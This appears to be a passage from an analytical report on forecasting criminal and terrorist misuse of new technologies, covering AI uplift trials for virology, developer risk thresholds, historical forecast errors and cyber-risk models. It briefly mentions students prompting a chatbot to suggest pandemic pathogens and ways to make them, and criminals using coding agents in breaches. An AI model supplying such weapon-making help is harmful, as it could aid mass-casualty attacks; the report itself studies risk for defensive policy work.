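| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But they were closer than the superforecasters on the effect of AI. They expected it to raise success by about a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double success, and the pooled estimate was that AI multiplied success by 1.4. The results therefore don't clearly show that the superforecasters understood the problem better, especially since only 17 virologists took part.

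Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They expected 7 percent of people with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030.

Those forecasts may prove too low, as the forecasts about the written test did. The newest model in the trial came out in August 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since. The trial also tested beginners who had just learned to use AI, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. But a real attempt would also involve difficult steps that the trial left out, such as getting the materials and setting up a laboratory.

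### Developers' thresholds

AI companies judge biological risk themselves, and Anthropic and OpenAI both use two main thresholds. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could substantially help people with basic scientific training make known weapons. The higher threshold covers helping experts develop new kinds of threat.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more powerful Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

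The trial found that AI gave beginners little measurable help, but this doesn't contradict the decision about the lower threshold. Claude Opus 5.5 is much newer than any model in the trial, and a company can reasonably take precautions before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the protections for the lower threshold to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached that threshold. Participants in the trial had access to that model, but the trial was too small to show that it was safe. Because such precautions don't require proof of danger, someone who reads these decisions as forecasts of biological attacks is likely to overshoot.

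### From test results to real risk

Even a large effect in a trial can't be converted directly into the chance of an attack. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tries to connect the two for one scenario, an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group. He starts with how many people worldwide have various levels of training, then estimates how many could make a virus, how many would escape detection, how many would try, how often an attempt would start an epidemic and how many people would die.

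In his main AI scenario, an extra 10 percent of science graduates could make a virus as complex as influenza, and AI could also help them plan an attack. Nobody has yet added safeguards in response.

| Median estimate | Without this AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Range for that chance | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
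| Reviewers' estimate of that chance | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the risk grows only about sevenfold, because he assumes the newly capable people are less likely to try than specialists. Hardly anyone in either group tries. He puts the rate at about one in three million a year among people with a doctorate in laboratory biology. There are very few past cases to base this rate on, and doubling it for every group would roughly double the final risk.

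AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* makes a much more alarming claim, that the chance of a deliberate release grows "by orders of magnitude". The difference comes largely from how many people are assumed to have the skills already. The article argues that AI spreads the skills of a few hundred top virologists to hundreds of millions of people. Righetti thinks that tens of thousands of people could already make a virus, and that most people still couldn't, even with good AI help.

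The trial gives a rough idea of how far mid-2025 models were from Righetti's scenario. A rough calculation from its results suggests that AI raised the success rate on the core tasks by at most about 7 percentage points, and quite possibly not at all. The scenario requires a gain of 10 points on the harder task of making a whole virus. But the trial lasted only eight weeks, most participants hadn't yet graduated, and later models may do better. Righetti also helped run the trial, so it is not fully independent of his scenario.

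His estimates are most useful for showing where people disagree. The two ranges in the table overlap, so he can't be sure the risk with AI would be higher than someone else's estimate of the risk without it. But an extra 12,000 expected deaths a year would justify expensive safeguards.

### Why quiet years show so little

No known mass-casualty biological attack has followed the release of these models. We would expect this whether the yearly risk is 0.3 percent, the experts' lower estimate, or 1.5 percent, their higher one. The table assumes that the yearly risk is constant and that a reader initially considers the two estimates equally likely.

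| Years without an epidemic | Chance if the risk is 0.3% | Chance if the risk is 1.5% | Reader's confidence in 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 98.5% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 97% | 86% | 53% |
| 50 | 86% | 47% | 65% |
| 100 | 74% | 22% | 77% |

A reader would need to see more than 240 years without a human-caused epidemic to be 95 percent confident in the lower figure. AI will have changed beyond recognition long before then, so the outcome alone will never settle the argument. A single epidemic would be stronger evidence, but it could come from a laboratory accident, which the later survey also counted as human-caused.

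Failed attempts, arrests and signs of interest are more common than epidemics, so analysts can learn more from them in a shorter time. In face-to-face interviews, some of the former Boko Haram members said they were open to using mass-casualty weapons, although the group's use of AI had stayed conventional, HSToday reports. Their statements are evidence of interest, which is two stages short of a trial. The interviewer had worked on the group for almost a decade, and few terrorist groups have received that kind of attention.

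## What the cases share and where they differ

The table lists prominent forecasts from the eight cases. A case has more than one row if its forecasts went wrong in different directions or concerned different threats.

| Case | Forecast and date | Actor | Stage predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear terrorism | 2004: attack more likely than not within ten years | Terrorists | Large harm | No attack | Overshoot |
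| Drones | 2002–03: attacks on the United States (undated) | Terrorists | Large harm | A few foiled plots | Overshoot |
| Drones | 2008: a "niche threat", if applied to wars | Insurgents | No routine use | 469 armed groups in five years | Undershoot |
| Printed guns | 2013: common within about three years | Criminals, terrorists | Routine use | Few cases by 2016 | Overshoot |
| Printed guns | Late 2010s: the scare was over | Criminals, extremists | No routine use | Cases rose from 2020 | Undershoot |
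| Cyberterrorism | 1995–2012: "cyber Pearl Harbor" (undated) | Terrorists, states | Large harm | Brief power cuts in Ukraine, none by terrorists | Overshoot |
| Ransomware | From 1996: victims would never pay | Criminals | No routine use | About $1.25 billion in ransoms in 2023 | Undershoot |
| Software flaws | 2019: a worm using BlueKeep | Criminals | Large harm | Attacks, but no worm | Overshoot |
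| Election deepfakes | 2018–19: disrupted elections | States, campaigns | Large harm | Little measurable effect | Overshoot |
| Sexual deepfakes | 2020: missing from a ranking of 20 AI crimes | Individual abusers | None | At least 1.2 million children affected in one year | Undershoot |
| AI in cybercrime | 2018: scenarios, if read as forecasts for 2023 | Criminals | Routine use | Mostly demonstrations by 2023 | Overshoot |
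| AI in cybercrime | 2024: advanced use only by well-resourced attackers | Criminals | No success by others | One criminal stole data from 17 organisations | Undershoot |
| AI in terrorism | Until 2026: jihadists use AI mainly for propaganda | Terrorists | No routine use in attacks | Boko Haram units used it to advise commanders | Undershoot |
| AI and biological weapons | 2025: 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 | Anyone | Large harm | Not yet known | Open |

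Of the 13 forecasts with a known outcome, seven overshot and six undershot. Much of the difference depends on what attackers could already do without the new tool.

| Case | Existing alternative | What changed when uptake came |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological terrorism | Guns and bombs | The Islamic State held cities with laboratories (chemical weapons only) |
| Drones | Car bombs, mortars and gunmen | Companies sold cheap quadcopters that were easy to fly |
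| Printed guns | Factory-made guns | Hobbyists released a better design and helped beginners |
| Cyberterrorism and ransomware | Bombs for terrorists, other online fraud for criminals | Bitcoin let criminals collect ransoms |
| Software flaws | Old exploits that still worked | A new flaw took little work and opened up many machines |
| Deepfakes | Misleading edits, ordinary scam calls and manual photo editing | Apps left almost nothing to learn |
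| AI in cybercrime | Ready-made scripts and skilled people | Coding agents could carry out several steps alone |
| AI in terrorism and biological weapons | Web searches and human advisers | Chatbots answered questions at once (no known uptake for biological weapons) |

### Whether analysts overestimate uptake

Analysts have overestimated how quickly terrorists and hostile states would use new tools for spectacular attacks. Analysts have also been late to notice tools spreading among people who use them often, gain something each time and have no good alternative.

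The scale of the predicted harm best distinguishes the forecasts that overshot from those that undershot. All five settled forecasts of large harm overshot. The other eight concerned more ordinary use, and six of them undershot. The two exceptions, on printed guns and AI in cybercrime, were mainly too early.

We should partly expect this, because a disaster requires every stage of uptake to succeed, while routine use can grow from many small successes. It also reflects how the cases were chosen, since each starts with a new tool. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, write that no one outside al-Qaeda anticipated the attacks of 11 September 2001. The hijackers used existing tools, knives and airliners, so the attacks don't appear in the table. A list that started with disasters would contain more undershoots.

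The type of actor matters too. Forecasts that terrorists would soon move beyond guns and bombs overshot, but the undershoots on drones and on Boko Haram both involve groups fighting wars. Such groups attack often enough to spread the effort of learning a new method over many attacks. Forecasts about states overshot on both elections and cyberattacks, where states had cheaper methods or feared retaliation.

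Forecasts about criminals overshot three times and undershot three times. The difference seems to depend on whether the tool brought in new money. Ransomware did, while BlueKeep mostly gave criminals another way into computers they could already enter. Only one case involves individual abusers, who had perhaps the weakest alternative of any group, and that forecast undershot.

Short deadlines produced several of the overshoots. The forecasts about printed guns and AI in cybercrime would have looked much better with ten years instead of three or five. But more time doesn't help if the switching condition never holds, and the nuclear forecast was still wrong after twenty years. Short deadlines don't always lead to overshoots, either. The 2024 British judgement about who could make advanced use of AI was out of date within two years.

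Attackers can also adopt AI while keeping a familiar method. Someone planning a knife attack, for example, can ask a chatbot for advice and still use the knife. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) finds only limited evidence that AI improved the results of the 2025 terrorist plots beyond what traditional methods would have achieved. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) cites a similar finding from OpenAI, that malicious users often work faster within their existing methods and gain little new ability. A tool that adds to an old method is easy to try, so many people may take it up without doing much more harm. An analyst can therefore underestimate how many attackers will use AI and overestimate the damage.

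### Why these cases can't give a general rate

Thirteen forecasts are too few to show how often analysts overshoot. Even if they were a random sample, seven overshoots would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 29 to 77 percent.

The cases are also far from random. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) warns that without systematic records, people judge forecasters by a few spectacular and unusual events, which are more likely to be failures. As an invented example, suppose analysts make 200 forecasts and get 160 right. If people remember half of the 40 failures and one in twenty of the successes, they will remember 20 failures and 8 successes. Failures will then make up about 71 percent of the forecasts they remember, compared with 20 percent of all the forecasts.

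Researchers have trouble avoiding this problem. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* notes that most arguments on either side rely on a few examples that suit the author. The blogger Dan Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that the three whose accuracy could be given as a percentage were right 3 to 10 percent of the time. Luu had to pick better forecasters for comparison from memory, and admits this could have biased the results.

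Systematic studies have found intelligence agencies to be more accurate than their famous failures suggest. The political scientist Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, reports that American and British estimates of other countries' nuclear programmes were right well over 90 percent of the time, and that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, examined close to 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Nearly 80 percent of those he could test were correct, and accuracy improved sharply as the agencies learned from early mistakes.

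These findings may not apply to terrorists, who don't build reactors that inspectors can visit. The direction of error also depends on the question. American agencies have tended to overpredict how many countries would get nuclear weapons, even though they often underestimated a particular country's progress.

Undershoots are especially easy to miss because often no one published a forecast. Hardly anyone publishes a prediction that criminals will ignore a new payment system, for example. The ransomware row depends on remarks that Young and Yung recalled years later.

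Asking people what they used to expect doesn't solve this. In *Recollection Bias and Its Underpinnings*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2017) surveyed more than 900 American adults about terrorism. Over 60 percent rated the current risk no higher than they recalled rating it before the attacks. Since the attacks surprised most people, many respondents had probably revised their memories.

Some rows are also open to dispute. RAND's "niche threat" concerned the American homeland, and the 2018 scenarios were not meant as definitive forecasts. Without those two rows, six overshoots and five undershoots remain. Outcomes can be uncertain too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake sexual images are well documented, but that systematic data on how common they are remain limited.

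### Why forecasters raise false alarms

An analyst may issue a warning without thinking that an attack is likely. Suppose a missed attack would cost the analyst M in blame and a false alarm would cost F. If the chance of an attack is p, staying silent costs p × M on average, and giving a warning costs (1 − p) × F. A warning is the safer choice whenever

p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the analyst should warn whenever the chance is above 5 percent. When the chance is just above 5 percent, about 19 in 20 warnings will be false alarms, even if the analyst judges every risk correctly.

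Blame also depends on the kind of attack. McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011), in *A policy maker's dilemma*, asked 111 Princeton students how much they would blame the government for failing to stop various attacks. On a scale from 0 to 6, attacks with a hijacked plane scored 3.5 on average and truck bombs 2.9, although the students thought terrorists were more likely to use a truck bomb. In further experiments, emphasising an attack's likelihood affected how people wanted to spend money beforehand, but not how much blame they assigned afterwards. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to prepare for the most upsetting attack instead of the most likely one. But results from students may not hold for voters or ministers, and the plane and truck experiment did not compare blame for a miss with blame for a false alarm.

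Agencies do get blamed for false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers describe how critics attacked American intelligence for missing 9/11 and then for wrongly reporting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. They argue that agencies warn more readily after a miss and less readily after a false alarm, without getting any better at telling real threats from imaginary ones. In the formula, if a miss goes from 19 times as bad as a false alarm to three times as bad, the threshold for warning rises from 5 to 25 percent. Their argument fits the timing of the nuclear and early drone warnings, which came within a few years of 9/11, but it doesn't predict that agencies will always be too alarmed.

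Money may also influence forecasts. Brito and Watkins (2012), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, compared warnings about cyberattacks with the claims about Iraq before the 2003 invasion. In *Threat inflation in cybersecurity policy* (2011), a summary of their work, they suggested that security contractors might create demand for their products as well as meet it. *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply on a Princeton technology policy blog, disputed that the threat was exaggerated. Both sides were partly right, since the "cyber Pearl Harbor" never came but ransomware did a great deal of damage.

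The fact that a forecaster benefits from alarm doesn't prove that its forecast is biased. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* that government forecasts took more interpretation to score than others but succeeded about as often. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre benefits when people take cyber threats seriously, yet it underestimated who could make advanced use of AI.

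Forecasters can also be too alarmed even when they have no incentive to be. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they considered 90 percent likely to be true were true only 57 percent of the time. In one pair of questions, Friedman asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than the Islamic State since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 questions they added up to 110 percent on average.

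People seem to find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false. Friedman suggests that this may help explain why people exaggerate threats, because they tend to think an outcome is more likely if it comes to mind easily. A detailed story about an attack can make the attack seem more likely, even though every extra step makes it less likely.

But the officials were also too confident when they dismissed a claim. Statements they considered 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time, so the same overconfidence could produce undershoots. The survey measured quick judgements, mostly about facts. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident.

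These pressures can affect forecasts most where there is little data. Downes and Hobbs (2017) report that estimates of the likelihood of a nuclear terrorist attack differ by a factor of up to a billion.

Knowing a lot about a tool does not necessarily help with predicting who will use it. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and specialists in the field did no better than other people. *Futurism's Track Record*, a less systematic reading of old predictions, similarly suggests that they were more accurate about what would be possible than about when it would happen or how it would affect society.

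Luu instead found that forecasters with deep knowledge of a subject did best, but these were the ones chosen from memory. The cases offer some support for Wise. Virologists greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed in a laboratory, and a specialist in computer viruses saw little use in a book that described modern ransomware.

### Why forecasters miss a rise

Forecasters often assume, usually sensibly, that the future will resemble the past. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule of assuming that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur.

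The rule fails when something starts to grow quickly. For Colombia in 2024, it would have predicted one drone attack, but there were 38. Continuing the trend in a straight line would then have given 75 for 2025, about half the actual 149. Forecasters in the tournament made a similar mistake about AI, which reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening so early, and experts 8.6 percent.

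Sceptics can also overlook alternative routes to an outcome. Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that pessimists often dismiss a technology because one step looks difficult, when any of several routes would do. Armed groups, for example, acquired drones by buying quadcopters instead of converting kit-built aeroplanes. If three independent routes each have a 33 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 70 percent. In practice, routes share some steps, so the gain is smaller.

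Late detection makes this worse because the forecaster starts from too low a level of use. Evidence of Boko Haram's chatbot training took about three years to appear. If use doubles every year, then after three years actual use is eight times what the evidence shows.

Analysts may also focus on the wrong attackers. Panetta ranked criminal hackers below states and extremists, and the London group ranked AI-assisted stalking low. In both cases, the total harm depended more on how many attackers there were than on what each could do.

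### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A good warning may lead people to stop an attack, which makes the forecast look wrong. In *Better forecasts*, Vanston says the best forecasts often fail to come true for this reason. Tetlock and Mellers point out that if an agency had held usable information about the 9/11 plot, the attacks would not have happened. Some of the most useful forecasts may therefore be hard to identify from outcomes alone.

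The millennium bug, a fear that computers would misread the year 2000, shows why it is hard to tell whether a forecast was wrong or preparation prevented the harm. Preparations cost roughly $300 billion, and little went wrong. Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Russia and South Korea also had few problems, despite doing little to prepare. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* replies that software companies distributed fixes worldwide, which protected people who had done nothing themselves.

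Comparing prepared and unprepared places works only if protection is limited to the places that paid for it. Guards at one power station, for example, don't protect the next one. But removing weapons-grade uranium from one country makes every other country safer, so we would learn little from comparing countries.

Several other kinds of evidence can help separate prevention from a lack of interest.

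| Evidence | If prevention worked | If attackers had little interest |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests, seizures and failed attempts | Common | Rare, even where police looked |
| Similar targets with weak protection | Attackers hit them | Attackers leave them alone too |
| Timing | Attempts fall after the new measure | Attempts were already rare |
| Attackers' own records | Plans that they dropped because of the measure | Few serious plans |

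BlueKeep fits the right-hand column because no worm appeared even though many computers stayed unpatched. Crowds in Western cities have little protection against small drones, yet terrorists there have rarely tried to use them. Al-Qaeda's anthrax project fits the middle column better because the invasion of Afghanistan interrupted it.

Difficulty is a third explanation, and it can be mistaken for prevention. Aum Shinrikyo's work on biological weapons failed even though nobody stopped it. To credit prevention, an analyst would need to show that someone interrupted an attempt that had a reasonable chance of success. Al-Qaeda's attempts to buy uranium show interest, but not whether better security or the difficulty of the task did more to prevent a bomb.

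### How technology forecasts do in general

Technology forecasts don't consistently overshoot. Fye and colleagues found that technology arrived later than predicted about as often as it arrived earlier. In the 2022 tournament, the same groups that underestimated AI overestimated climate technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured 0.01 million. The repeated overestimates of terrorist disasters therefore need a more specific explanation, such as the strength of the existing alternatives or the blame forecasters would face for missing an attack.

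Accuracy rates depend heavily on what counts as success. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed 81 forecasts for about 2020, taken from works published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, giving partial credit for a near match. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts of information technologies, such as sensors and communications, scored 0.87, compared with 0.65 for forecasts of technologies with physical effects, such as guns and armour. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) found a similar gap in 100 forecasts from 1967. Fewer than half of all the forecasts were good and timely, compared with about 80 percent of those on computers and communications.

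By contrast, Kott and Perconti report that only 14 percent of the long-term forecasts in Fye's study succeeded. In that study, the event had to occur within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would succeed only if the event came between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to the deadline. They also removed caveats such as "if research succeeds", which made some forecasts bolder than intended.

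Their high score is weak evidence about uptake. They asked whether a system worked or was on sale, because its use in war depends on politics as well as technology. They also did not count important technologies that the forecasters had missed, though they considered such omissions just as serious an error. By their standard, most of the tools in the eight cases would count as successes. Armed drones, printed guns, ransomware and deepfakes all worked, though criminals and terrorists took years to adopt some of them.

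Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Experts made most of the forecasts in the eight cases, and many of those forecasts were right about the tool but wrong about the date.

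## How to forecast AI misuse

Many of the forecasts in the eight cases started with a tool and the worst thing anyone could do with it. A forecaster can avoid some of those forecasts' errors by starting with the people who might use the tool and the methods those people already have. The table applies this approach to a hypothetical fraud.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Name the actor | 200 groups that trick companies into sending them money |
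| Name the purpose | A large payment from each victim |
| Name the existing alternative | Emails that pose as a supplier |
| Ask what the AI tool adds | Phone calls in the cloned voice of the victim's manager |
| List missing complements | Bank accounts that can receive the money and move it on |
| Estimate each stage | How many groups would gain by switching, try it and succeed |
| Set a date and a test | Number of cases in one year that police confirm |
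| Name the signs that would change the forecast | More confirmed cases than expected, or banks closing the accounts |

How much AI adds depends on how well the old method works, which is why RAND compared drones with other weapons from the attacker's point of view, in what it called a "red analysis of alternatives". A group whose emails still fool people gains little from a cloned voice, but it would gain a lot if its targets stopped trusting emails.

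A shortage of something else the misuse requires can limit uptake. If the 200 groups' bank accounts could handle only ten large payments a year in total, the groups could collect no more than ten a year, however good the cloned voices became.

Many current warnings come with no way to test them. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June 2026 that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. A forecaster could make this testable by giving a probability that VulnCheck will add at least 990 exploited flaws to its list in the first half of 2027, twice as many as in the first half of 2026. A rise that large wouldn't prove that AI was the cause, but everyone could agree on whether it had happened.

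The test also has to define what counts as AI use in an attack, as the 84 percent claim about ransomware showed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes one who believes that attacks that "include AI" already cost far more than $20 billion a year. The FBI's complaint centre recorded less than $1 billion in AI-related losses for 2025. Even with perfect reporting, the two figures could differ widely if they define AI use differently.

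Rassler and al-'Ubaydi recommend watching five areas for signs that a forecast about terrorists should change: groups' failed experiments, their efforts to counter an enemy's technology, new weapons that states use, hobbyists' projects and improvements to commercial products. In 2008, for example, a hobbyist posted a video of a remote-controlled helicopter firing a pistol. The video showed what was possible but was a poor guide to timing, because the Islamic State first killed with a drone eight years later. Failed attacks and sales to known criminals are better evidence that use is near, because they come later in the adoption process.

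### A worked example

Suppose the AI method beats the old one for 10 percent of the 200 groups. Half of those groups each try it once within a year. Forty percent of these attempts succeed, and half of the successes become known. The table also shows the results if the AI method is better for 40 percent of the groups and nothing else changes.

| | AI better for 10% | AI better for 40% |
|---|---|---|
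| Groups that would gain by switching | 20 | 80 |
| Groups that try it within a year | 10 | 40 |
| Successes | 4 | 16 |
| Reported successes | 2 | 8 |

The share of groups that would gain by switching matters most because it has the most room to grow. If every group that stood to gain tried the AI method, the 4 successes would rise to 8. If every attempt succeeded, there would be 10. But if the AI method became better for all 200 groups, there would be 40.

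This share can also rise quickly, because many groups have similar alternatives and reach the switching condition at about the same time. In the invented example near the start, the share goes from 10 to 40 percent in about a year. A better tool would probably also succeed more often. If the success rate rose from 40 to 50 percent over the same period, there would be 20 successes instead of 16.

Reported cases lag behind successful ones because some successes never come to light and others take time to investigate. Suppose the share is 10 percent in the first year and 40 percent in the second, and each report appears a year after the fraud. By the end of the second year, the groups have succeeded 20 times, but an analyst has seen only 2 reports.

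The forecast should give the expected number of reported cases, which people can check, as well as the estimated total. If there are ten attempts in a year, each with a 20 percent chance of becoming a reported success, the chance of no reports is 11 percent. When attempts are few, a year without reports is weak evidence that nobody is using the tool.

The number of reports in a year can show which share was closer to the truth. Six or more reports would have less than a 1 percent chance if the share were 10 percent, and about an 84 percent chance if it were 40 percent. A forecaster could therefore decide in advance to switch to the higher estimate if at least six reports arrive. Until then, a forecaster who thinks the two shares are equally likely should publish both forecasts. Publishing only the average of 5 would be misleading, because 5 reports is a less likely result than either 2 or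 8.

### The PPOu framework

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the evidence about AI misuse into plausibility, performance and observed use. Plausibility means that an AI system can do a harmful task at all. Performance covers how well, cheaply and reliably it does the task compared with other tools. Observed use is what people actually do with it.

The framework helps forecasters avoid treating a demonstration as a forecast of use. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that could cause a pandemic and explain how to make them. The exercise drew policymakers' attention, but it didn't test whether the chatbot was more useful than a search engine, so it showed plausibility but not performance. Later studies that made this comparison had less clear results.

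Performance tests have limits as well. In one experiment, researchers sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by AI. Legislators answered the AI letters only a few percent less often. A lobbyist could therefore fake public support with AI, but the experiment can't measure how many lobbyists would want to. For many harmful uses, researchers can't ethically run a realistic test.

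Goldstein and Sastry recommend recording who actually uses the system, what they use it for and how often. Each can differ from what analysts expected. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that publishing the source code for encryption would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

The framework suits the procedure above because it includes a comparison with existing tools. But it produces a structured judgement with no probability or date, and Goldstein and Sastry don't test the framework on past forecasts. They point out that it covers only the uses someone has thought of. They mainly discuss people using AI and say little about agents that act by themselves.

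### Technology assessment

Technology assessment is the study of the wider consequences of new technologies, usually the unintended ones. *Monitoring new and emerging technologies in order to prevent extremism* (Büscher and Kusche, 2025) adapts it to deliberate harm. Its main concept is the "affordance", a use that a particular person sees in a technology. The same product can have different affordances for a hobbyist and a terrorist, depending on their aims, situation and culture.

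In 2021 a German research project surveyed experts on extremism and technology in two rounds, letting them reconsider after seeing a summary of the first answers. The project identified 64 suitable experts, and 17 completed both rounds. They rated translation software, social media bots, deepfakes and digital avatars as both very useful to extremists and likely to be available soon.

The written comments were more informative than the ratings. One expert doubted that deepfakes would change propaganda much, because its audience already accepted edited videos. The expert was comparing deepfakes with the existing alternative, and evidence from elections has since supported this view. Another expert thought Islamist terrorists were unlikely to use digital avatars, out of respect for senior ideologues. Some Islamic State supporters did object to an AI-generated presenter in 2024, but the experiments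 continued.

The project also held a workshop in 2022 on the metaverse, a planned virtual world that Facebook's owner had recently announced. Earlier reading had not suggested that virtual reality needed attention, so the topic came from the company's publicity rather than from signs of interest among extremists. The 13 participants, only two of whom specialized in security or criminology, imagined how extremists might behave under different levels of freedom and security, but didn't estimate how likely any of this was.

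The approach helps most in the early steps of the procedure, where a forecaster has to think of actors, purposes and reasons not to switch, but it can't replace estimates of each stage. Büscher and Kusche ran the survey only once. They would like to repeat it regularly, which would make it easier to see whether the experts' judgements came true.

### Quantitative models of cyber risk

Some researchers have begun to quantify the risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran a pilot on one step of an attack. Murray and colleagues then modelled nine types of attack in full, from amateur phishing to state espionage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) breaks down the world's cybercrime losses by type of attack.

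| Model | Main inputs | Output | Checks so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, March 2025 | AI test results and experts' estimates | Chance that criminals create and deploy malicious software | Discussion among the experts |
| Nine attack types, December 2025 | Past attacks, AI test results, estimates from people and an AI model | Expected yearly losses with and without AI | Expert review, and a comparison of people with the AI model on one attack type |
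| Cybercrime losses, July 2026 | Number of attempts, success rate and harm per success | A breakdown of $500 billion in yearly losses | None, because the numbers are illustrative |

In the pilot, experts looked at hacking exercises of increasing difficulty. For each one, they estimated a criminal group's chance of success with help from an AI model that could solve that exercise but nothing harder. Their estimates rose from 25 percent without AI to 30–35 percent with the models of the time, and to 40–65 percent with a model that had mastered the exercises. Seven experts answered every question, and the results leave out two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

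The larger study multiplies four factors, from the number of attackers to the harm per success. The chance of success is itself the product of the chances at several steps, so small gains at each step can greatly increase it. For example, if AI raised the chance at each of five steps from 60 to 70 percent, the chance of completing the attack would rise from about 8 to 17 percent.

Nine experts made the estimates for ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each had to make 50 estimates, so for the other eight attack types Murray and colleagues had an AI model play five different experts. For ransomware, the only type where the two groups could be compared, the human experts expected AI to increase losses much more than the simulated ones did, in some cases over ten times as much. If the same is true of the other eight types, the published increases for them are too small.

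For seven of the nine types, modelled losses were higher when attackers used the best AI of the time. They were lower for state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because of how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. In an invented example, a typical attack costs $10 million, but rare disasters raise the average to $30 million. If a simulated expert raises the typical cost to $12 million but leaves out the disasters, the average falls to about $12 million, even though the typical attack costs more.

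The study also doesn't estimate whether or when attackers will fully adopt AI, which is the central question in the fraud example. It covers how many more attackers AI might attract, but it assumes that all of them have complete access to AI and use it fully. In the fraud example, this would mean that all 200 groups used the AI method, with 80 successes a year instead of 4. The study is therefore a guide to the harm after complete uptake. Murray and colleagues also leave out new defences, and they say that the results are not a forecast.

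*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* shows how much such models depend on numbers that nobody can check. It assumes 500,000 ransomware attempts a year against small and medium-sized businesses, of which 20 percent, or 100,000, succeed and cost $550,000 each, for a total of $55 billion. Leak sites named far fewer victims, 2,122 of all sizes in the first quarter of 2026, or about 8,500 a year at that rate. The assumption could still be right, because many victims never appear on those sites. The paper warns against using its numbers to decide whether to release a model.

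AI companies have used simpler measures. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that the company Magic set its limit at a tenfold fall in the cost of attacks. In a 2023 draft, OpenAI proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an attacker's productivity on important tasks, but the company later dropped the measure. Both measure uplift, which is closer to the switching condition than a test score is, but neither shows who would switch. In the invented example about software flaws, the attacker still waited almost two years after a tenfold fall in the cost of a new exploit if the exploit reached no new machines.

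None of these models has a track record of forecasts, partly because data is lacking. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tried to classify the trend in AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies but could not, because no available source recorded how far AI was involved in each breach. Modellers of AI misuse could follow the example of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System and start by forecasting something that others already count, such as the number of ransomware victims listed on leak sites.

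### Where AI may break the older pattern

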